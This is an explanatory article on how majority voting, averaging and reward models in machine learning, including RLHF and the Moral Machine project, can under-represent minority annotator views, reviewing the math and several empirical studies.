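# Whether averaging annotators' preferences erases minority views

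## How many judgments become one label, reward or rule

In machine learning, aggregation combines several people's judgments of the same item into one label, score or decision. These people, called annotators, might mark a social media post as hateful or harmless, rate a text from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Developers then train AI systems on the combined results, and often test the systems against them too. Critics argue that aggregation erases distinct clusters of opinion, especially those of minority groups, because the final data keep only one judgment per item even when annotators disagreed. How far this is true depends on the rule that combines the judgments and on how the annotators disagreed.

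### From votes to a label

The usual reason for asking more than one person is to reduce error. Suppose each question has a right answer and each annotator finds it 80% of the time, independently of the others. A single annotator is wrong on one question in five, while a majority vote of three is wrong on about one in ten.

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, describe the common ways of settling on one label. Majority voting keeps the label that most annotators chose and discards the other votes; a project can drop tied items or give them to one more annotator. In expert adjudication, a skilled annotator decides each item's label. Probabilistic aggregation, which goes back to Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates how reliable each annotator is for each label and weights the votes accordingly. If the judgments are ratings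 on a scale, a project can also take the mean.

Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Majority voting was the most common method reported for reaching a final label, at 34%, followed by manual curation by experts, at 14%. For 46% of the datasets with labels, the papers did not clearly report any method. Only three papers used a probabilistic model, one of them just to filter out spammers. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, still describes majority voting as standard practice.

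*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) points out that majority voting and expert adjudication both assume that one correct label exists and that the majority or the expert is more likely to choose it. This is reasonable for factual questions, where the discarded votes are mostly mistakes, but it may be false when annotators are judging whether a joke is offensive.

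The same assumption shapes quality control. Klie and colleagues report that some projects estimate annotators' performance from how far they depart from the majority, then retrain or remove those who differ most. A probabilistic model can have a similar effect by giving less weight to annotators who keep dissenting. In Klie and colleagues' survey, 29 papers also mention filtering out items according to how well the annotators agreed. A view can therefore be lost before the labels are combined.

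### Spread, peaks and groups

The charge of erasure runs together three things that can occur separately: a wide spread of opinion, a spread with several peaks, and a social group that differs from everyone else. The difference shows in a small example. Ten people rate an answer from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), and their ratings fall in one of these patterns:

| Pattern | Gave 1 | Gave 2 | Gave 3 | Gave 4 | Gave 5 | Mean |
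|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peak, narrow | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| One peak, wide | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Two peaks | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The mean rating is 3 in every row. In the first two rows, 3 is also the most common rating, so the mean is a fair but limited summary. These distributions are unimodal, meaning they have one peak, however wide. In the last row, half the raters gave 1 and half gave 5. This distribution is multimodal, and its mean describes a middling opinion that no rater held.

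A majority vote cannot settle the last row either, since each group has exactly half the votes. If one person changes their rating from 1 to 5, the mean rises only to 3.4, which still matches neither group's rating. The majority label becomes 5, which matches the larger group's rating but leaves no record of the four people who gave 1.

Annotators can disagree widely without forming clusters, and clusters don't necessarily reflect a social divide. Two peaks in the ratings may come from two readings of an ambiguous question, or from a difference in taste that is unrelated to age, sex or nationality. A social group can also differ from the rest without producing a second peak. If a tenth of the raters belong to a group that scores answers half a point lower than the rest on average, the overall distribution may well keep a single peak, and the group lowers the overall mean by just 0.05. "Minority"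 in this debate sometimes means people who share a background and sometimes people who share an opinion, and evidence about one kind does not carry over to the other.

An obvious fix is to publish the label distribution, the share of annotators who chose each label, instead of only the winning label. This shows how much annotators disagreed but hides who disagreed. Suppose ten annotators judge two posts, and each post is labeled "offensive" by 6 votes to 4. Annotators 7 to 10 might dissent on both posts, or they might dissent on the first and annotators 1 to 4 on the second. Both posts have a 60% to 40% distribution either way, but four people are outvoted twice in the first case and nobody is in the second. Over a hundred such posts, a fixed bloc of four would lose every vote, whereas if dissent fell at random, each annotator would side with the majority about sixty times.

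Prabhakaran and colleagues make the same point when they rank datasets by how much annotation detail they include. Most include only the aggregated label. Some include the distribution of labels, which misses systematic differences between annotators. Others include annotator-level labels, which link each judgment to an anonymized annotator, and a few add the annotators' backgrounds. Annotator-level labels are enough to find the bloc of four. Only the backgrounds would show whether those four share a social group, and even then, the four might have misread the instructions in the same way.

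### From comparisons to a reward

Chatbots add two more stages. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's flaws, divide it into three steps:

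1. Annotators judge the model's outputs, most often by choosing the better of two answers.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a second model that learns from these choices to give any answer a score.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores.

The pooling happens in step 2. Standard pipelines, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes them, fit one reward model to everybody's judgments together. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden score *r* and assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

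$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a one-half chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these chances. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, explains that developers fit the scores by minimising the sum of −log *P*(chosen ≻ rejected) over all the recorded comparisons. This gives the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

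Suppose six of ten annotators prefer A to B. For that pair alone, A's best-fitting lead over B is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. The figure is the same whether all ten people wavered with a slight lean towards A, or six were firmly for A and four firmly for B, because the model has no term for who is judging.

Taking a majority vote before training loses more information about the minority's view. This is standard when several annotators judge the same pair, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of annotator disagreement. The vote records A as the winner and discards the four votes for B. The model then fits that pair better the further it scores A above B, so only the other data and the limits of training restrain the gap.

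Averaging also tends to lose the strength of people's preferences. Annotators may mark their preference on a scale of five or eight steps, but Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced the result to a binary signal. In an example from Casper and colleagues, actions of type A are always worth 1 to an evaluator. Those of type B are worth 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% the evaluator overlooks their value and counts them as 0. Binary comparisons will favour A, although B is worth 4 on average.

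In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as now only one part of this late stage of training, alongside instruction tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. RLHF mainly shapes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Lambert writes that AI-generated comparisons now work about as well as human ones in academic research, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. As of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Outsiders therefore mostly have to use research datasets to test whether averaging erases minority views, and those datasets may differ from what the laboratories use.

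### Three places to lose a view

A minority view can disappear in the label, in the reward, or in the trained model's behaviour. It disappears from the label when a vote or an expert discards the dissenting judgments. It can disappear from the reward even when the training data includes every judgment, because the reward model gives each answer one score for everyone.

The third loss comes from the reinforcement learning itself. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes the single reward model as a majoritarian compromise around which later optimisation concentrates the model's behaviour. In the 6-to-4 case, A scores higher than B and step 3 raises the average score, so with no restraint the model would learn to give A every time. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, a Kullback-Leibler divergence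 (a measure of how far two distributions differ) with weight β. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the best policy, meaning the model's probabilities of giving each answer, has odds of (0.6/0.4)^(1/β) in favour of A. With the same reward model, the trained model gives A 60% of the time when β = 1, which matches the annotators' split, and about 98% of the time when β = 0.1.

Casper and colleagues report that reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's output, and they cite work by Santurkar and colleagues in which models trained with RLHF expressed a narrow range of political views. They also give a case where less variety is better. If a model gives "yes" a 90% probability, it is better for it to answer "probably" every time than to answer "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth.

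### Where the charge came from

Concern about losing minority views in aggregation predates RLHF. Klie and colleagues trace it to a 2011 paper by Lease, which warned that majority voting might drown out valid minority voices. In 2021, Prabhakaran and colleagues tested whether this happens in labels for hate speech, emotion and sentiment. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) showed that averaging people's moral preferences into one decision rule for self-driving cars can result in a minority getting its way in less than its proportionate share of disputes.

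Casper and colleagues did connect these two studies to RLHF in their July 2023 survey. They wrote that when preferences differ "the majority wins, potentially disadvantaging under-represented groups", and cited both studies and a 2023 paper by Kirk and colleagues. In October 2023, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick wrote in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that taking the mean across groups "can squash multi-modal beliefs", and cited the same two studies. Gilbert was also an author of the survey.

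The two studies apply to RLHF only by analogy, because neither trained a reward model. One examined labels, and the other analyzed a mathematical model of two groups. "The majority wins" and "reduction to the mean" also describe different rules, as the raters who gave 1 and 5 show. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons of many answers follows neither rule exactly. In effect, it ranks the answers by a Borda count, a voting rule that credits an option for each rival it beats. The survey had less evidence from RLHF itself. In three well-known projects, annotators agreed with each other and with researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. These figures show that people disagree, but not whether they disagree in clusters. The survey could cite only one study as evidence of clusters, by Biyik and Sadigh in 2018.

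Two 2026 papers still claim that aggregation erases minority views, one more cautiously than the other. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper, states without qualification that majority voting and averaging suppress minority viewpoints. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, a study of one hate-speech dataset, treats the extension of this claim to reward models as an untested hypothesis. Its data have only three annotators per post, and it concedes that a 2-to-1 split could come from one person misreading the post.

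## Averaging preference vectors in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that collects people's judgments about self-driving cars in unavoidable accidents. In each dilemma the car's brakes have failed and there are two possible outcomes. The car might hit a wall and kill its three passengers, for example, or swerve and kill an athlete and his dog, who are crossing on a red light. A visitor sees 13 dilemmas per session and chooses the outcome they prefer in each.

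The site was built to study how people judge such cases. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed using people's answers to decide what a car should do. It reduced 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 per person, to a single decision rule by averaging. Feffer and colleagues later worked out how much this kind of averaging disadvantages a minority. In their model, a minority is a smaller group whose members all have the same preferences, whatever their backgrounds.

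### One vector per person

Noothigattu and colleagues describe each outcome, x, with 23 numbers. These record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many victims there are, and how many belong to each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, female doctors and dogs. A person's preference vector, θ, is a list of 23 weights, one for each number. The outcome's score for that person, θ · x, is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight.

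The chance that someone prefers outcome x to outcome y depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\big(\theta\cdot(x-y)\big)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a vector to each person's answers and averaged all 1.3 million vectors. In an accident, the car would use the average vector to score each outcome and choose the one with the highest score. They intended this only for dilemmas that the car cannot avoid and the law does not settle.

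Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the vectors partly for speed, since a car has a split second to decide and cannot evaluate 1.3 million models in that time. They also proved that, among vectors of this kind, the mean comes closest to reproducing people's average score for every outcome.

Another of their theorems shows that, given a model like this one, many common voting rules, including plurality voting and the Borda count, accept the highest-scoring outcome as a winner. This seems to remove the problem of choosing a rule, but only after averaging has combined the voters' models into one and settled any conflict between them.

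Their tests could not show much about minorities either. In a simulation, they drew every voter's vector from the same bell-shaped distribution, so there was no separate cluster of minority opinion for averaging to erase. On the Moral Machine data, they compared the averaged model's choices with a Borda count over the individual models. The two picked the same winner in 98.2% of cases with two outcomes and 95.1% of cases with ten. With two outcomes, a Borda count is close to a majority vote, so the 98.2% figure shows that averaging usually agrees with a rule under which the same people can lose every time.

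### The minority's share of disputes

Feffer and colleagues reduce the population to two groups. Everyone in the majority has the preference vector θ_A, and everyone in the minority, a fraction α < 1/2 of the population, has θ_D. All vectors have length 1, so the two groups' vectors differ only in direction. The averaged rule points along (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_D.

The angle between two groups' preference vectors shows how often the groups disagree. A group prefers x to y when the difference x − y points less than 90 degrees away from the group's vector. Feffer and colleagues assume that the alternatives are symmetric, meaning that this difference is equally likely to point in any direction. Two groups whose vectors are at an angle φ then disagree in a fraction φ/180° of cases, so they never disagree at 0 degrees, disagree half the time at 90 and always disagree at 180.

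The average lies between the two groups' vectors, at an angle ψ from the majority's, so it departs from the majority's choice in ψ/180° of cases. All of these are disputes that the minority wins, because when the groups agree, the average agrees with both. Dividing by the fraction of cases in dispute gives the minority's share:

$$\text{minority's share of disputes}=\frac{\psi/180^\circ}{\varphi/180^\circ}=\frac{\psi}{\varphi},\qquad \tan\psi=\frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\varphi}$$

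If the minority makes up 30% of the population and its preference vector is at right angles to the majority's, tan ψ is 0.3/0.7 and ψ is about 23 degrees. The minority wins 23/90 of the disputes, or 26%. The table gives the results for 1,000 cases at four angles.

| Angle between groups | Disputed cases | Minority wins | Proportional number | Minority's share of disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 333 | 94 | 100 | 28% |
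| 90° | 500 | 129 | 150 | 26% |
| 120° | 667 | 140 | 200 | 21% |
| 150° | 833 | 105 | 250 | 12.5% |

Honest averaging always gives the minority less than its proportionate share. The shortfall is tiny when the groups are close, at six cases in 1,000 for an angle of 60 degrees, but it grows quickly after that. Beyond about 115 degrees, the minority wins fewer cases as disagreement increases. At 180 degrees, it wins none, because its vector shortens the majority's without turning it.

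Counting disputes leaves out how much each one matters to the people involved. Suppose the majority cares only about how many adults survive and the minority only about how many children do, which puts the groups at 90 degrees. The averaged rule gives each adult a weight of 0.7 and each child 0.3. If saving three more children means losing one more adult, the minority wins, since 0.9 is greater than 0.7, but it loses if only two more children would be saved. The minority gets its way where it has the most at stake relative to the majority, whereas a majority vote would ignore these stakes. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 argument by Shirali and colleagues that averaging is a principled choice when the size of the scores matters and not just their order.

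### When groups misreport their preferences

The figures so far assume honest reports, but averaging gives people a reason to misreport. The same incentive arises when people's comparisons train a reward model. Suppose the groups are 60 degrees apart and the majority is honest. If a 30% minority is also honest, it turns the average by 17 degrees and wins 28% of disputes. By reporting a vector 115 degrees from the majority's, it could turn the average by 25 degrees and win 42%. It cannot do better, since Feffer and colleagues prove that no report can turn the average more than arcsin(α/(1 − α)) away from the majority's report, which is 25.4 degrees when the minority's share α is 0.3.

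The majority has a stronger strategy. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can report a vector that makes the average point in the direction of the majority's true vector. To do this, it leans its report away from the minority's just far enough to cancel the minority's sideways pull. This is always possible because the majority has more than half the total weight.

This determines the outcome of any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, a pair of reports in which neither group can do better by changing only its own. In any such equilibrium, the average must equal the majority's true vector, because otherwise the majority would change its report to make them equal. The majority therefore wins every dispute. With a 30% minority, the minority reports a vector at right angles to the majority's true vector, and the majority reports one 25.4 degrees from its true vector on the other side.

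An equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' true vectors is below a limit:

$$\varphi<\pi-\arcsin\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

The limit is 154.6 degrees for a 30% minority, so all four cases in the table have an equilibrium. It is about 125 degrees for a 45% minority. Above the limit, the majority's lean rotates its report so far that the minority would do better to pull the average from the opposite side. The majority would then want to lean the other way, so the reports never settle.

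The theorem may not apply well to crowdsourced answers. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that a group's members need not coordinate if everyone knows the group sizes and the direction of the average, because what is best for the group is best for each member. But one person among 1.3 million has almost no effect on the average, so they have little reason to work out a strategic report. Participants in the Moral Machine also judge dilemmas rather than state 23 weights, which makes a precise misreport difficult. The theorem applies better to organised blocs bargaining over a binding rule than to visitors on a research website.

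### Other rules for the same two groups

If each case is decided by majority vote, the 30% minority loses every dispute, whatever the angle between the two groups' preference vectors. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each weight separately, has the same result, because when 70% of people report the same vector, the middle value of every weight is the majority's. Feffer and colleagues point out that this median gives neither group a reason to lie, but that the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Averaging honest reports is therefore better for the minority than either rule. In their model, averaging becomes a tyranny of the majority only if the groups report strategically or are directly opposed.

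Random dictatorship picks one person by lottery and applies that person's vector to everyone. Nobody gains from lying, because a person's report matters only if the lottery picks them, and then they would want it to be accurate. On average, the minority wins 30% of disputes at every angle, but with a single draw it has a 30% chance of winning them all and otherwise wins none. A new draw for each accident would bring the minority's share close to 30% in the long run, but two identical accidents could then be decided differently.

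Feffer and colleagues cite economists who object that such lotteries leave too much to chance and do not suit major decisions. They add that people may trust their colleagues' judgment more than that of a randomly chosen member of the population.

Baharav and colleagues found a fixed rule that is proportional without a lottery. Their angular mean minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to people's vectors, whereas the ordinary mean minimises the weighted sum of squared straight-line distances. With two groups, the angular mean puts the collective vector exactly αφ from the majority's, so a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes. When the groups are 150 degrees apart, the angular mean is 45 degrees from the majority's vector, compared with 19 degrees for the ordinary mean.

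They also prove a guarantee for any number of groups. If the alternatives are symmetric, each group agrees with the angular mean on at least its population share of all comparisons. This standard counts comparisons on which everyone agrees, so a method can meet it even if the minority wins less than its share of disputes. At 120 degrees, the ordinary average meets the standard because it matches the 30% minority's preference in 47% of all comparisons, but the minority wins only 21% of disputes. At 150 degrees, the ordinary average matches the minority's preference in only 27% of all comparisons and fails the standard.

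The angular mean does not remove the incentive to exaggerate. A 30% minority whose vector is 60 degrees from an honest majority's could double the share of disputes it wins, from 30% to 60%, by reporting a vector 120 degrees from the majority's. The mathematics also does not establish that a minority is owed a proportional share.

### Proportional rules over many decisions

Another approach tracks which voters have already won. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies voting rules that make a series of decisions and give each group of like-minded voters its share of them. One of these rules, proportional approval voting, counts a voter's first win as 1 point, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and picks the series of decisions with the highest total.

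Suppose seven voters disagree with three others on ten decisions. A majority vote gives the larger group all ten. Under proportional approval voting, the larger group's seventh win adds 7 × 1/7, or 1 point. An eighth would add only 7 × 1/8, or 0.875, and would take away the smaller group's third win, which is worth 3 × 1/3, or 1. The rule therefore gives the larger group seven decisions and the smaller group three.

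Proportional approval voting requires all the decisions to be known in advance, which is impossible for car accidents. A rule called Sequential Phragmén can decide each case as it arrives, with somewhat weaker guarantees. Because its result depends on which voters won earlier cases, it too may treat two identical accidents differently. Chandak and colleagues note that no proportional rule in this setting can guarantee that voters won't gain by misreporting their preferences.

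Chandak and colleagues tried such rules on the Moral Machine data. They considered 13 answers per person too few for accurate individual models, so they fitted one model for each of the 197 countries with more than 100 responses. Each country's model then acted as one voter. For comparison, they trained a single combined model on 100 responses from every country. In each of 100 rounds, every country voted for its favourite of 100 possible outcomes.

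The combined model chose the same outcome as a simple plurality vote in 84% of rounds. Five rules designed for proportionality agreed with these two less often. They spread wins much more equally between countries, as measured by the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. Poorly served countries also did better under these rules, with the country at the 25th percentile getting its favourite outcome more often.

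Training on equal numbers of responses from each country therefore did not blend the countries' views in proportion. The concern applies to more than averaging vectors, because the combined model, like a reward model, is a single model fitted to pooled comparisons.

But from a pool of 240,000 outcomes, Chandak and colleagues chose the 500 that the country models ranked most differently, because the models mostly agreed about outcomes chosen at random. The 84% figure therefore describes contested cases, not typical accidents. The minorities in this experiment are countries, each with one vote regardless of population. Fitting one model per country had already pooled dissenters' views with those of their compatriots.

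### From two groups to real voters

Feffer and colleagues used no human data, so their results show what averaging can do to a minority but not how often it does so. They work in two dimensions, which is harmless with two groups because two vectors always lie in a single plane, and they prove that any equilibrium lies in that plane too. With three or more groups, the vectors may not all lie in one plane.

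The assumption that each group is uniform has more effect. The vectors of a divided group partly cancel out when averaged. If half of the majority's vectors pointed 30 degrees to one side of its centre and half 30 degrees to the other, its pull on the average would fall from 0.7 to 0.61, against 0.3 for a united minority. Feffer and colleagues say that their concerns do not vanish when opinions vary within groups, but their calculations cover only uniform groups. Majorities may also change with the issue, so someone in the minority on passengers versus pedestrians may be in the majority on young versus old.

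They also give every vector the same length, whereas Noothigattu and colleagues average the vectors as fitted. In that model, a person whose choices follow the scores more consistently has a longer vector and so more influence on the average. A small group with firm views could therefore have more influence than its size alone would give it.

Symmetry is the hardest assumption to defend for accidents. In the example with adults and children, the minority wins 26% of disputes if differences in every direction are equally likely. It would win none if every dispute set one child against one adult, and all of them if every dispute set three children against one adult. Percentiles of independent quantities fill a cube evenly, and a cube does not look the same from every direction, so using them as features does not quite produce symmetry, although Baharav and colleagues suggest that it does. However,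 their angular mean remained proportional when they tested it on asymmetric alternatives.

The loss also depends on how far apart people's vectors are. Baharav and colleagues examined 137 voters' vectors from the Moral Machine data and found an average angle of 20.7 degrees between pairs, with a maximum of 53.5. In the two-group model, a 30% minority would win 29.8% of disputes at the average angle and 28.7% at the maximum, so it would lose very little from averaging. The ordinary and angular means of the 137 vectors were only 0.03 degrees apart. The voter worst served by the ordinary average still agreed with it on about 81% of comparisons.

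The ordinary and angular means also stayed close when voters disagreed more. In data on who should receive a donated kidney, 404 voters were 57 degrees apart on average, and the means differed by 1.2 degrees. To produce a clear difference on the Moral Machine data, Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features that made voters' disagreements vary most, which raised the average angle between voters to 80 degrees. The worst-served voter then got 0.4 times a proportional share of agreement under the ordinary mean and 1.9 times under the angular mean. In samples they selected to have a few widely separated clusters, the ordinary mean often fell short of proportionality, while the angular mean did not.

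These measurements suggest that averaging does little harm to most people in the Moral Machine data, but 137 vectors are too few to rule out a small, sharply opposed group among 1.3 million people. More vectors might not help, because about 14 answers are too few to estimate 23 weights well. In a simulation by Noothigattu and colleagues with only ten features, the fitted models picked the same collective winner as the voters' true preferences 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100.

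## Majority labels for hate speech, emotion and sentiment

Unlike averaging, a majority vote on a label gives annotators in the minority no influence, which matters most if the same people are repeatedly outvoted. In 2021, Prabhakaran and colleagues examined whether majority labels represent all annotators about equally well and whether they represent some social groups better than others.

Prabhakaran and colleagues reanalysed three datasets. In the first, annotators marked posts from the social network Gab as hate speech or not. In the second, annotators rated the sentiment of texts on a five-point scale, which the researchers reduced to positive or negative. In the third, annotators picked the emotions expressed in Reddit comments from a list of 27, or chose "neutral". The researchers kept six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise) and treated each as a separate yes-or-no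 task, making eight tasks across the three datasets.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Judgments | Judgments per item | Judgments per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27,665 | 18 | 86,529 | 3.1 | 4,807 |
| Sentiment | 14,071 | 1,481 | 59,240 | 4.2 | 40 |
| Emotion | 58,011 | 82 | 211,225 | 3.6 | 2,576 |

### Agreement with the majority

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared each annotator's labels with the majority labels for the same items. Their measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

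$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two sets of labels match, and p_e is the share expected to match by chance if each side assigned its labels at random but used each one as often as it actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If an annotator and the majority each mark half of the posts as hateful, the expected chance match rate is 50%. If they actually match on 70% of posts, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.4.

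The majority label matched most annotators about equally well for joy and, to some extent, sadness, but not for most of the other tasks. On disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. On sentiment, more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators had very low agreement with it. The majority label therefore represents some individuals much worse than others, though a low kappa can have several causes.

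A label's rarity can lower kappa even when raw agreement stays the same. Suppose an annotator and the majority match on 94 of 100 posts. If each marked 50 posts as disgusted, kappa is 0.88. If each marked only four, with one in common, kappa is 0.22. Most labels in the emotion data are rare. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the data, reports that "neutral" makes up 26% of all labels, leaving an average of less than 3% for each emotion. Rarity is only part of the explanation, though, because the paper also reports relatively high agreement on fear, which is rare, and relatively low agreement on annoyance, which is common.

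Annotators in the emotion task could also disagree for reasons that have little to do with values. An annotator who chose "annoyance" where the others chose "anger" counts as disagreeing about anger. Annotators had to identify the emotions the writer was expressing, so an outvoted annotator may have misread the writer. All 82 annotators were native English speakers from India, and they weren't shown who wrote each comment or which forum it came from.

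Each annotator's own vote also counts towards the majority label, which raises kappa. Three people who labeled posts by tossing coins would each match the majority 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.5. With four or five coin-tossers, kappa would be about 0.38. The sentiment texts had about four annotators each, and the average kappa was only around 0.4. Unless one label was much more common than the other, this is hardly better than coin-tossing, so there may have been little consensus among the annotators to dissent from.

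The sentiment annotators judged only 40 texts each on average, which makes their individual agreement scores unreliable. If every annotator had a true kappa of 0.4 and the two labels were equally common, about a fifth of them would score below 0.3 by chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that some low scores will come from people who were careless or misunderstood the task.

Even a reliably low kappa doesn't show that the dissenting annotators share a view. The 27 annotators who departed from the majority on disgust might have agreed with each other, or each might have departed in a different way. Prabhakaran and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test for a distribution with several peaks, which would be hard to detect from yes-or-no labels. Annotators can split 2 to 1 even if their views of how hateful a post is cluster around a single peak, as long as that peak lies near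 the line between yes and no.

### The gap between Black and White annotators

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared social groups in only one of the three datasets, the sentiment data, because it recorded the annotators' backgrounds. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a significant difference (p = 0.03). Moderates averaged 0.42, conservatives 0.40 and liberals 0.38, but neither these differences nor the one between men and women was significant.

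The racial gap of 0.05 in kappa is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was 0.26 for White annotators and 0.27 for Black annotators. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen Black annotator would have a lower kappa than a randomly chosen White annotator about 55% of the time. The racial gap is also only slightly larger than the gap between moderates and liberals, which could easily be due to chance.

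The reported statistics also have a problem. Prabhakaran and colleagues used a one-way analysis of variance, which compares the differences between group averages with the spread within groups. For race, they report F(2, 2387) = 3.77 and p = 0.02. The second number in brackets should be the number of annotators minus the number of groups. With three groups, 2,387 implies 2,390 annotators, but the dataset had only 1,481, so the number could not be higher than 1,478. Prabhakaran and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

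The test may have counted some annotators more than once, which would make the evidence weaker than it looks. If race explained the same share of the variation among 1,481 annotators, F would be about 2.3 and p about 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

Prabhakaran and colleagues left the smallest minorities out of the comparison by excluding groups with fewer than 50 annotators. The excluded annotators included two who were Middle Eastern, four who were Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander and one who was non-binary. They also did not report results by age, although they credit the data to *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), a paper on how sentiment tools treat old age.

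In a separate study, Ding, You and colleagues collected sentiment ratings from more than 1,000 crowdworkers and found that demographic differences had a significant effect. This makes it more plausible that groups differ, but it does not show that a majority vote would regularly override one of them.

### Chatbot safety ratings designed for comparing groups

A better test needs many annotators per item and enough people from each group. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides such data for chatbot safety. Annotators judged a chatbot's last reply in conversations where people had tried to provoke it into giving unsafe answers.

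Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people in the United States for the part of the dataset that compares groups in depth, aiming for equal numbers from each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. Each of the 350 conversations was judged by all 123 people, whereas most annotation projects have only three to five annotators per item. Annotators answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and their judgment counted as "unsafe" if they saw any of the 16 problems.

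Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The 19 included 14 of the 61 men but only five of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine annotators. Most of those removed may well have been careless, but someone who sincerely considered every conversation safe would have failed the same check.

Replacing the majority label of the remaining 104 annotators with a safety expert's label would change the label on 34% of conversations, from "safe" to "unsafe" on 30% and from "unsafe" to "safe" on 4%.

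Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used the same data in *GRASP* to test whether members of a social group judge alike. They scored each group by dividing the agreement among its members by their agreement with everyone else. A score above 1 means members agree with each other more than with outsiders. To see whether a score could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the annotators' backgrounds and recalculated it.

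Age and gender made no significant difference on their own. Among the racial and ethnic groups, only Latine annotators scored significantly above 1, at 1.14. The differences were larger when race and gender were combined. White men scored 1.26. Asian women scored 0.54, which means they agreed more with annotators outside their group than with each other.

Only the score for White men remained significant after correction for multiple tests. That score comes from nine people, who chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", while the ratio for all annotators was about two to one. White men made up 9% of this pool, but they are not the minority that critics of majority voting usually have in mind.

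Agreement was low even among White men, who scored 0.22 with each other and 0.17 with everyone else on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. The ranking of groups also depends on the measure. Latine annotators had the highest within-group alpha of any racial or ethnic group, but White annotators agreed most when agreement was measured as the average share of a group that chose its most popular answer. The rankings probably differ because alpha, like kappa, gives less weight to agreement on a common label such as "safe".

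Differences between world regions were clearer. The *GRASP* analysis also covered 4,309 people from 21 countries who had judged whether social media posts were offensive. Six of the eight regions scored significantly above 1, and three still did after the correction. Sub-Saharan Africa scored highest, at 1.36. An American dataset would miss this kind of disagreement, even if it were carefully balanced by race and gender.

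### Sexism labels when the minority wins

In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) examined what majority voting leaves out by giving each post in two sexism datasets the label that the fewest annotators had chosen. They use "minority" to mean the outvoted opinion and make no claims about who held it.

In one dataset, three annotators per post sorted sexist posts into 11 types. Five of these types, including threats, dehumanisation and backhanded compliments, are harder to recognise and often more harmful. These five types made up 11% of majority labels, 12% of expert labels and 26% of minority labels. Pandya and colleagues conclude that outvoted annotators often notice sexism that the majority misses.

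Random mistakes would produce a similar pattern, however. Suppose a type of sexism never occurs, but each of three annotators wrongly picks it 5% of the time. It would be the majority label on only 0.7% of posts but the single dissenting vote on about 14%. A rule that always picks the least popular label will therefore favour rare labels.

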